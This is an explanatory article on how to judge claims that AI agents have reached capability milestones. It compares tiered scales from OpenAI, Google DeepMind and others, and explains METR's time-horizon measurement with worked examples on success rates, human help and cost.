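# How to judge whether AI agents have reached a stated capability milestone

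## What a capability milestone is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions, such as running programs or using websites. A system that reads a folder of invoices, enters them in a ledger, finds that the total is off and goes back to look for the error is an agent, while a chatbot that answers a single question is not. People who build agents or try to forecast them often describe progress as a series of capability milestones. A capability milestone is a stated level of ability that a system either has or has not reached, such as "can do research tasks that take a person a few days". Published scales arrange these levels in order.

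Two careful people can look at the same test results and disagree about whether an agent has reached a milestone worded like this, because the wording leaves out most of what they would need to know.

### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the wordings of two leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents as systems that plan and carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, with "little to no human oversight". Including the oversight condition makes progress awkward to measure, because independence becomes part of the definition of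 an agent. It is more useful to treat autonomy, meaning how far an agent works without human involvement, separately from capability, since a very capable agent can still need constant supervision and an agent doing something trivial can work alone for days.

An agent is built around a model, usually a language model, which turns an input into an output and cannot open a file on its own. The harness (some developers say "scaffold") is the software around the model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also includes recovering from failures and determining when to stop among the harness's functions. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), changing the harness can improve an agent's performance while the model stays the same.

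A test result therefore belongs to a model and a harness together. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) admit in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, that this is uncomfortable, because it is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its parts and because testing the bare model would reveal little about what users get. So anyone who claims a milestone has to name the harness as well as the model.

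Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial, and distinguishes what the agent reports from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the trial ends. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database, so a sound scoring rule checks the database.

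### The blanks

Judging a milestone requires a criterion, the observable result that would count as reaching it. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examines claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. He argues that a usable definition must be possible to fail, because one "that cannot be failed cannot be passed". The argument is conceptual, and nobody else has yet tried his scoring method, but any milestone stated in words can leave such details unspecified. A milestone for agents needs to specify seven things: the tasks, the humans for comparison, the success rate, the length of the task, the amount of human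 help, the cost and number of attempts, and who certifies the result.

The tasks should be chosen before the test, because a developer who picks them after seeing what the system does well can nearly always produce a pass. They should also stay private, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, because a system that saw the answers during training can score well without the ability being tested. The tasks also have to be clear, and Anthropic suggests that two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. If the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, and the scoring program looks in only one folder, an agent can fail even though its script works.

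A human baseline is the measured human performance that an agent's result is compared with. Burnell and colleagues want the humans to do the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and access to tools, and they propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a question about general mental ability but would be a poor choice for bookkeeping, where an employer wants to know how the agent compares with bookkeepers. The choice of sample can decide whether an agent is judged to have reached the milestone, because the median adult and the trained specialist set very different standards. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) reports that many published baselines rest on small samples of people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students or collaborators, and that some give the humans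 different test items from the models.

A milestone must also specify what share of tasks an agent has to complete to count as able to do them. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's level as the highest level of task complexity at which the share of tasks it completes exceeds a threshold set beforehand. Suppose an agent completes 95% of the tasks at level one, 85% at level two and 60% at level three. The same agent would be at level two with a threshold of 80% and at level three with a threshold of 50%.

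"Three days of work" could mean that the agent runs for three days, or that it completes a job that would take a skilled person three days. An agent might run all weekend on something a clerk finishes in an afternoon, or do a clerk's week of work in twenty minutes. Only the second meaning reflects ability, and researchers can measure it by timing people. It also matters whether the three days are one job or many small ones, because early mistakes in a long job spoil later work. If an agent has a 97% chance of getting each hour of a 24-hour job right, and never repairs an error, its chance of completing the whole job is 0.97²⁴, or about 48%.

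Human help is probably the detail that milestone announcements most easily leave out. An intervention is a human correction, hint or decision made while an agent is working on a task, and researchers count interventions differently. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an unbroken stretch of steps under human control as one event. *HAS-Bench* (2026) uses the human share of all steps. If a person takes over once for ten steps in a 100-step run, the first method gives one event and the second gives 10%. If the person instead takes over ten separate times for one step each, the first method gives ten events and the second still gives 10%. A count of takeovers would miss a hint typed to the agent while it keeps control.

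Users also step in for different reasons. Huq and colleagues describe users correcting an error, getting the agent out of a loop, or adding a preference they had forgotten to mention, such as a brand of toothpaste. It seems unfair to count a forgotten preference against the agent. Whoever sets the criterion has to decide in advance whether such cases count.

A milestone should state cost and the number of attempts together, because someone with enough money can keep trying. Anthropic distinguishes the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, while the chance of three successes is 0.75³, about 42%. The 98% is relevant only if someone can cheaply identify a successful attempt, and the stated cost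 should then cover all three attempts and the checking. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a scale for rating released agents, repeats an earlier warning that evaluations which leave out cost can rank agents misleadingly.

The last question is who certifies the result. Burnell and colleagues ask for an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. Naik and colleagues record the strength of the evidence separately from the rating, with levels that run from documentation up to independent testing. Their own scale has not yet been validated, but the separation is sensible because a developer's report that a milestone was reached is a different finding from an outside laboratory's, even when the score is identical. Aguilera Briones would also record who gains from the verdict and who has the power to change the rule. A developer's interest in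 a pass is a reason to want the rule in writing before the results come in, though it does not make the claim false.

### Once, reliably, in practice

People who say an agent "can" do something may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the system can do the task once. A single well-documented success is enough, provided that nobody did the hard part for it without disclosing this. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to look for such successes, called an open-world evaluation. Researchers give an agent a long, messy, real task and study closely what happens, instead of scoring hundreds of short tasks automatically. This can reveal an ability early, but it covers too few cases to give a success rate.

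Reliability is a separate property. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering and divide it into four parts: whether the agent behaves the same way when the same task comes round again, whether it copes with small changes in conditions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. An average success rate conceals all four. Consider two agents that both succeed on 60% of attempts. One always completes the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, so its owner soon learns what to give it. The other has a 60% chance on every task, every time. The consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use takes the success rate p for each task over repeated runs, computes (2p − 1)², and averages over tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.04. (An agent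 that always fails also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate beside it.)

Whether an agent is used in practice depends on people and firms as much as on the system. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* that even if AI systems reach an agreed threshold of capability, industries will need many further innovations before they benefit. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes inventing a method from building products and from users adopting them, and warns that evaluating a model does not show whether the products are useful. Use also does not prove that an agent is reliable. A firm may use an agent that fails four times in ten if checking its work takes a minute, and refuse one that fails once in a hundred if the failure means a wrong tax return.

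### Three days of bookkeeping

In an invented example, a company says that its agent can "do three days of bookkeeping unaided". An outside accountant gives the agent one attempt at each of ten jobs, each of which took a qualified bookkeeper about three working days. The agent completes six correctly. The accountant's staff intervene nine times, always with a short answer or correction and never by taking over the books. Three interventions occur in two of the correct jobs, and the other six occur in the jobs that the agent fails. The agent therefore completes four jobs correctly without help.

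Of two business owners reading the result, one may want an agent to assist a bookkeeper who will be there anyway, while the other wants it to do the books while the bookkeeper is on holiday.

| Blank | Owner who wants an assistant | Owner who wants a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, length and human baseline | Ten jobs, three days each for a qualified bookkeeper | The same |
| Success rate | At least 50% | At least 80% |
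| Meaning of "unaided" | Nobody takes over; at most one intervention per job on average | No interventions; a job with any help counts as a failure |
| Attempts | One per job | One per job |
| Cost per successful job | Below the bookkeeper's pay of 600 dollars | The same |
| Certification | The outside accountant | The same |
| Result | 6 of 10, with 0.9 interventions per job: pass | 4 of 10: fail |

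If each run costs 200 dollars, the ten runs cost 2,000. That is about 333 dollars for each of the six jobs the first owner accepts, plus something for the staff's time, and 500 for each of the four the second accepts, so cost does not explain why the owners reach different verdicts. They require different success rates and define "unaided" differently, and either difference alone is enough to change the verdict. If the bar is the first owner's 50% but help is banned, as the second owner requires, the agent fails with four successes in ten. If help is allowed but the bar is 80%, it fails with six.

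Neither owner is being unreasonable. What would be unreasonable is to pick between the two columns after seeing the six and the nine.

Even the pass is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that finished at least half of these ten jobs might not finish at least half of all such jobs. An agent whose true success rate was exactly 50% would finish six or more out of ten about 38% of the time. An agent whose true rate was 80% would finish six or fewer about 12% of the time. Ten jobs are too few to distinguish these two agents reliably. Sixty successes in a hundred jobs would be much better evidence, since an agent with a true rate of 50% would do that well only about 3% of the time. But timing one bookkeeper on a hundred three-day jobs takes 300 paid working days.

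## What the tiered scales say about agents

A tiered scale is an ordered list of stages of AI capability or autonomy. The best-known scale with a stage for agents is OpenAI's, which has five levels. OpenAI presented it to employees in July 2024, and the public learned of it through the press. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* reports that executives and other senior leaders wrote the levels, considered them a work in progress and planned to show them to investors and others outside the company. Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document with a different, shorter set of definitions, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists.

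| Level | Bloomberg's description | OpenAI's document |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | Converses with people | Has conversational language |
| 2. Reasoners | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools | Solves problems at human level |
| 3. Agents | Spends several days taking actions for a user | Can take actions |
| 4. Innovators | Comes up with new innovations | Can aid in invention |
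| 5. Organizations | Does the work of an organisation | Does the work of an organisation |

The two versions set very different standards for agents. An AI system that opens a web page and presses a button has taken an action, so one that can do a three-minute errand counts among "systems that can take actions". Spending several days acting for a user is a very high standard if the days measure how long the work would take a skilled person, but a low one if they measure only running time. Neither version gives a success rate or says how much help the user may give. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI* has a third version, in which agents act "independently or from human instruction", which seems to describe nearly all software.

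Bloomberg doesn't put the phrase about several days in quotation marks, so it may be a reporter's paraphrase. The shorter definition comes from a company document, so anyone who describes level 3 as "agents that work for days" is relying on the less official wording.

### Whether OpenAI has declared level 3 reached

OpenAI does not appear to have published a test for level 3. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken only loosely about the levels. In September 2024 he said that o1, a model built for reasoning, was taking the company to the beginning of level 2. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) quotes him predicting that level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly". Windows Central reported that by December he was indicating that OpenAI had reached level 2.

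The company's first agent followed in January 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes a system that looks at web pages in its own browser and types, clicks and scrolls. In the launch video, transcribed in GoTranscript's *AI Operator Launch* (2025), a presenter defined agents as systems that "can do work for you independently". A web article, *OpenAI Unveils 'Operator'*, quotes Altman as saying at the launch, "This is our beginning to enter Level 3." The quotation is second-hand, and even if it is exact, the claim would be hard to disprove, because a company can begin to enter a level with a system that fails most of the time. Operator plainly met the definition in OpenAI's document, but Altman's remark did not mention working for several days.

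When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its executives talked about AGI instead of numbered levels. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it was reasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). The launch materials made no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

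Even a formal claim of AGI would not have settled whether level 3 had been reached. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, complained that AGI appears nowhere among the five levels, and wondered whether it would arrive at level 4, level 5 or an unlisted level 6. The answer had commercial consequences at the time, because Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had attained AGI. By 2026, Brockman said, no contract still depended on the term.

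So the public record contains a vague definition of level 3, a stricter paraphrase of it, and a remark about beginning to enter it.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published a more careful scheme eight months before OpenAI's levels became public. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate systems by performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and by generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do that well. Their performance levels are:

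- Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional, which they first called Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every human

A system can receive any of these ratings for a narrow task or for most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is superhuman but narrow. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT "Emerging AGI" because it was competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks.

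A system's rating depends heavily on the comparison with "skilled adults." A system that translates contracts better than 60% of professional translators would be rated Competent at translation, one step above the bottom. Yet it would beat almost everyone in the broader sample of adults that Burnell and colleagues propose, most of whom cannot translate a contract at all.

Morris and colleagues deliberately propose no benchmark for their scheme, and they hesitate to say what share of tasks a system has to pass. Their definition of Competent AGI refers to "most cognitive tasks", but they expect the share required in testing to be very high, though probably below 100%. A system that reached the level of the median skilled adult on 65% of tasks would meet the definition but fall short of that share. It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level, since a tester only has to find tasks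 that people can typically do and the system cannot. Morris and colleagues also want new tasks to be added to the tests over time, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do.

Another of their principles is that a system reaches a level by demonstrating that it can do the required tasks to the required standard, whether or not anybody uses it. The reason is that law, ethics and social attitudes can keep a capable system out of use. A system that could do a pharmacist's job would be no less capable if the law reserved that job for humans.

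This is a sensible rule for separating what a system can do from what society does with it, but it makes the test conditions very important. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but think it may be only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work. They therefore also ask for realistic tasks that people value. For agents, demonstrating capability and using realistic tasks lead to the same test, because the most convincing way to show that a system could work for several days is to let it do so, with the interruptions and changing websites it would meet in use.

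Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale. At level 0 a human does everything, and at levels 1 to 5 the AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and an agent, respectively. An expert drives the work while a human gives guidance or does parts of it, whereas an agent is fully autonomous. Such an agent would have to act as people intend without continuous oversight and consult them when appropriate. They thought this level had not yet been reached and was likely only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence.

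The word "agent" therefore names the middle of OpenAI's scale and the top of DeepMind's autonomy scale. In its loosest sense, OpenAI's "agent" is a program that clicks buttons, while DeepMind's "agent" probably needs abilities at the 99th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. Axios remarked in 2024 that neither company's five levels mention systems acting on their own initiative. That is true of DeepMind's performance levels, but only because the paper treats autonomy separately. In the paper's framework, greater capability makes more autonomy possible, and designers and users decide how much to give a system.

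### Scales for autonomy alone

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) take that separation further in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement, and grade it by the user's role. To show that the grades do not depend on the model, they imagine the same request at every level, with the same model, tools and computer. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

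At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and opens the browser while the agent suggests search terms or completes a line of code. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent both plan, and they divide up the reading and data analysis, but the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the research but asks which literature deserves a closer look, and the user can pause it and request changes without taking over. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent asks only when it needs something like a password, can't get past an obstacle, or wants to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

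Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose among these arrangements, for instance by making a capable agent ask before every step. Commercial products give this some support. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the agent asks permission before consequential actions, as it would with an approver, but the user can also take over the browser, as a collaborator could. Feng and colleagues rated Operator at level 2, while Altman reportedly saw it as the start of OpenAI's level 3. Both could be right, because level 3 measures something different on each scale.

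Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when it has to be measured. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks without help from a user. If it reaches a preset success rate, it counts as level 5. If it does not, the user gives approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent reaches that rate. Suppose the rate is 80%, and an agent completes 55% of the tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice. It is rated level 3. If the developer then puts in a better model, leaving the rest of the design alone, and the agent completes 85% without help, it is rated level 5. Greater capability has raised its autonomy level, which had looked like a design choice.

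It may be better to rate capability and permitted autonomy on separate scales. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil point out that the user roles give no method for assessing what an agent can do. They rate capability from C1 to C5 and allowed autonomy from A1 to A5. An organisation first assesses capability, which sets the most autonomy it could allow, and then considers how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. Commands to a running chemical plant can't be reversed, for example, unlike a coding agent's changes to a shared repository. They compare this approach with employment, where a person may be able to do a job alone but still need a signature. However, their capability levels are still described only in words. C4 means that an agent can plan and complete tasks from a goal, but a reader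 still has to decide which tasks and how often it must complete them.

A different approach is to rate one task at a time. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) comes from a research group that tracks AI progress. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks, but its descriptions are too broad for following the automation of AI research. One of them is analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch's researchers wrote a list of more than sixty narrower tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, and rated each one from 0 to 5:

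- 0: nobody uses AI for the task, or it adds nothing.
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient, for looking something up or polishing a text, but the same people do the work in the same way.
- 2: AI assists and brings a real improvement to parts of the task, while a human mostly drives and reviews everything.
- 3: AI collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction. A human makes the decisions and puts the pieces together.
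- 4: AI leads. It completes most of the task from a general request, and a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.
- 5: AI is autonomous and does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

Other people call these ratings AL0 to AL5, and Anthropic has since used them for its own research. Epoch AI admits that they are "quite subjective". For example, the boundary between 3 and 4 is unclear because close direction is hard to distinguish from supervision. A researcher who sends an agent six messages a day might honestly describe the arrangement as either.

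The ratings also don't measure task length. An agent gets a 5 whether it completes a ten-minute check or a month-long project unaided. Average ratings can mislead too. If AI leads on thirty of sixty tasks and contributes nothing to the others, the average is 2, the same as if it merely assisted with all sixty.

### What numeric gates look like

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) addresses this vagueness by attaching numbers to five levels, from AAI-0 for fixed scripts to AAI-4 for full AGI. It borrows the idea of a long ladder from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they could extract. Chojecki scores an agent from 0 to 1 on ten qualities, including autonomy, planning, memory, tool use and the ability to revise itself, and combines the scores in an index. To reach a level, an agent must meet that level's numerical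 conditions, called gates.

To pass AAI-2, for example, an agent has to keep improving itself for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. It must also retain 80% of its baseline index for seven days while websites and software libraries change and nobody repairs the agent. For AAI-3, which Chojecki calls "Baby AGI", it has to remember a project for at least 30 days. It must also find and install a new kind of tool by itself, and the resulting improvement has to disappear when testers remove the tool.

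Conditions like these are useful because an agent can clearly fail them. But Chojecki chose the numbers himself, and he calls them defaults that each field may tighten. He explains why an agent should have to keep its gains while its surroundings change, and why testers should remove the new tool to see whether it caused the improvement. He does not explain, when he sets out the gates, why memory should last 30 days rather than 10 or 90. He sets no figure for the required rate of self-improvement, so whoever runs the audit has to publish one beforehand.

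Some of the numbers also depend on choices further back. The autonomy score starts from the number of actions an agent takes without interruption, divided by a cap that the tester picks for the field, with 1 as the highest possible score. Take an agent that performs 300 actions between human checks. With a cap of 400 it scores 0.75, which is enough for AAI-3. With a cap of 600 it scores 0.5 and falls short of the 0.6 required for AAI-2. (This leaves out a later adjustment, for which the tester again picks the reference points.)

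The index also gives strange results. It is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so a zero on any quality makes the whole index zero. An agent that never revises itself therefore scores zero overall, however well it does everything else. The lowest level requires an autonomy score of 0.95 on scripted work, while the highest requires only 0.90. This is reasonable, since a payroll script needs no supervision, but it again shows that autonomy is weak evidence of ability.

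### One agent on every scale

Suppose an agent takes on coding jobs that would each occupy a skilled programmer for two working days, and spends about two days on each. Once a day a person reads its work, answers its questions and sometimes changes its direction. The agent finishes eight jobs in ten, writes code about as good as the median professional's, and cannot modify itself. Such an agent is plausible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete, put the company's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours (two working days) or more.

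| Scale | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI level 3, document wording | Reached | The agent takes actions |
| OpenAI level 3, Bloomberg's wording | Doubtful | Two days is barely "several", and a person steps in daily |
| DeepMind performance, Morris and colleagues | Competent, narrow | It matches the median skilled adult, in coding only |
| DeepMind autonomy, Morris and colleagues | Level 4, "expert" | It drives the work and a person gives guidance |
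| User roles, Feng and colleagues | Level 3, consultant | It plans and works, and the user advises |
| Capability and permission, Zheng and colleagues | C4 and A3 | It can work from a goal, but a person supervises |
| Automation rating, Epoch AI | 4, "leads" | It does most of the job and a person corrects its course |
| Numeric gates, Chojecki | AAI-1 at most | It does not improve itself |

A company that wanted to sound advanced could truthfully rate its agent a 4, and a critic could rate the same agent a 1 just as truthfully, without the two disagreeing about the agent.

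The verdicts depend on details that an announcement would probably leave out. If the daily visitor only signs off on risky changes, that person counts as an approver, and the agent moves up to level 4 on the user-role scale. If the visitor decides how to fit the pieces together, the automation rating drops to 3. The DeepMind performance rating also requires a comparison with a range of programmers, which a record of eight jobs in ten does not provide.

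If the daily check were removed and the agent did equally well, it would move to the top of DeepMind's autonomy scale, the user roles and the automation ratings. Its performance rating would stay the same, and it would still fail the gates for AAI-2. If instead the daily check stayed and the jobs grew from two days to five, the only verdict that would clearly improve is the one under Bloomberg's wording of level 3.

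Most of the published scales contain no measure of how long a job is, though people often talk as if they led up to an agent that works for days. Chojecki's scale has some time limits, but they concern keeping a memory and staying in working order, so an agent could meet them while doing only short jobs.

### Do the stages come in order?

On some scales, a system has to reach the levels in order. A system that outperforms 90% of skilled adults at a task also outperforms 50% of them, so it can't be Expert at the task without being Competent at it. OpenAI's levels, however, name different activities, and their definitions don't require a system to reason before it can act, or to act before it can invent. A good warehouse manager can work for months without supervision and be unable to solve a doctoral problem in physics, while a physicist who can solve it may be bad at finishing projects.

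Any argument for the order of the levels has to be based on how the technology develops. Altman made such an argument when he predicted that reasoning would soon lead to agents. This was plausible, since an agent that cannot work out why a step failed will make little progress. Operator appeared four months later. Its release supports his prediction if level 3 means taking actions, but it doesn't show whether agents can work for days. Goldman suspected from the start that OpenAI might announce a breakthrough that skipped a level or two.

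The order of the levels looks weakest at invention. The document describes level 4 as AI that can "aid in invention". AlphaFold was doing something like that in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it is neither a chatbot nor an agent. A defender of the scale can reasonably answer that OpenAI meant general systems, but the wording doesn't include that restriction.

A newer case, from mathematics, involves general systems. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said that current models were solving mathematical problems that had been open for a hundred years, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. New proofs of that kind would surely count as innovation. Yet Business Standard reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps, and 59.3% on a set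 of realistic office tasks. AI seems able to reach level 4 without a dependable level 3, since it can produce new mathematics while failing more than half the time at ordinary multi-step work.

Brockman has an interest in the claim, and he was speaking of models in general, so the mathematics and the office scores may belong to different systems. The benchmarks also don't test jobs lasting several days, although an agent that often fails at shorter jobs is unlikely to be dependable at longer ones. The better reason to take the case seriously is that failed attempts matter less in mathematics than in office work. A correct proof is valuable even if the system produced a thousand bad ones first, provided that someone can check it, but someone who hands over the accounts for a week can't throw away 999 attempts. If level 3 requires reliability, invention seems to have come before it. If level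 3 requires only that an agent can work for days once, the mathematics may even be evidence that it has been reached, since solving an old problem could involve a long chain of work.

Another objection to OpenAI's scale is that its upper levels describe more than human-level ability. No single person can do the work of a large company, so an AI that did it would surpass every individual, and Morris and colleagues reserve the word "superhuman" for that. On this view, the scale passes from human-level AI to superintelligence without marking the transition.

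Part of the objection can be answered. Bloomberg described the levels as a way of tracking progress towards software that outperforms humans, so OpenAI never promised to stop at human level. Running an organisation also doesn't require genius. Many shops and taxi firms employ nobody with a doctorate, and a few hundred copies of an AI no cleverer than an average employee might run one if they could coordinate. Together they would do a superhuman amount of work, even though the quality of their thinking would be ordinary. Level 4 is not obviously beyond human ability either, because people regularly invent things.

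The phrase "human-level" remains a problem despite this answer. The median adult would fail level 4, because most people never invent anything of note. On Bloomberg's description, the median adult would already fail at level 2, since most people don't have a doctorate.

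## Measuring how long a task an agent can carry

People who claim that an agent "works for days" may be counting the hours a skilled person would have needed for the same task, the hours the agent spent running, or the steps it took without losing track of its goal.

Suppose a shop's sales report counts some refunds twice. A data analyst would need 16 hours to find the cause (human time), while an agent finds it in 50 minutes (running time) after 140 commands (step count). If the shop's database were so slow that each command took ten minutes, the running time would rise to about 23 hours, though the job would be no harder.

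The best-known claims about how long agents can work don't all use the same measure. In late 2025 Anthropic said that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours and build a workplace chat app like Slack, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* That figure is running time. It suggests that the agent could keep going without breaking down, but it doesn't show how long programmers would have needed to build the same app, which might have been a week or three months. "Several days", in Bloomberg's account of OpenAI's level 3, also reads most naturally as running time. Chojecki's autonomy score starts from the number of actions between human checks, so it is based on steps rather than time.

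An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, which developed the measure, has had to correct people who mistake it for how long the agent runs. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the main authors explains that a horizon is the amount of "serial human labor" an AI can replace. "Serial" means that one piece of work follows another, as when one person works through a job, so a hundred unrelated one-hour errands don't count as a 100-hour task.

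Human time is useful for judging a milestone because it is a property of the task and doesn't change with the agent attempting it. Step counts depend on what the harness treats as a step. One agent may rename 5,000 files with a single command, while another clicks through them one at a time. Evaluators can still use step counts to check whether an agent forgets its goal, but only if the agents they compare use the same harness. Measuring human time is slow, though, because people have to do the tasks.

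### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It starts with a collection of software engineering and research tasks that can all be scored by a program. The shortest take a person seconds. One of the longer ones is to write software that processes payments and avoids duplicates when transactions arrive from different time zones in different currencies. Its instructions run to 3,000 words, and experts spent an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes on it. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, an otherwise critical essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks.

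METR then times people with relevant expertise and averages their successful attempts to get the human time for each task. If nobody completed or attempted a task, METR estimates the time.

Next, the agent attempts the tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, mostly in its own standard harness. This gives a success rate for each task, which METR can compare with the time humans take.

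The fourth step is to fit a curve to these results. METR uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the logarithm of human time as the predictor. The logarithm is there because the tasks range from seconds to days. On a logarithmic scale, going from one minute to two is as big a step as going from one hour to two. The curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. When β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

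The last step is to read the horizons off the curve. The 50% horizon is h. For any other success rate q, the horizon is h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, and the two are closer together when the curve is steeper.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026), the current version of the measure, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The first five rows below come from that release, and the last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The confidence interval is the range of plausible values given the data.

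| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The January values for the newer models are a little too high. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is a small change compared with the width of the intervals.

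### How fast the horizon grows

METR also fits a trend to the horizons of the leading models by release date and expresses it as a doubling time. The horizon has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The choice of starting date greatly changes the estimated growth, because the horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year with a doubling time of 196.5 days and about 17-fold with one of 89 days.

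The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old collection and 131 with the new one. Although the models hadn't changed, the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the originals.

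The trend is less sensitive to errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts, and guesswork in the times for tasks where no human succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that makes all the human times 30% too long raises every model's horizon by 30%, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. An error that grows with task length could affect it. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check for this.

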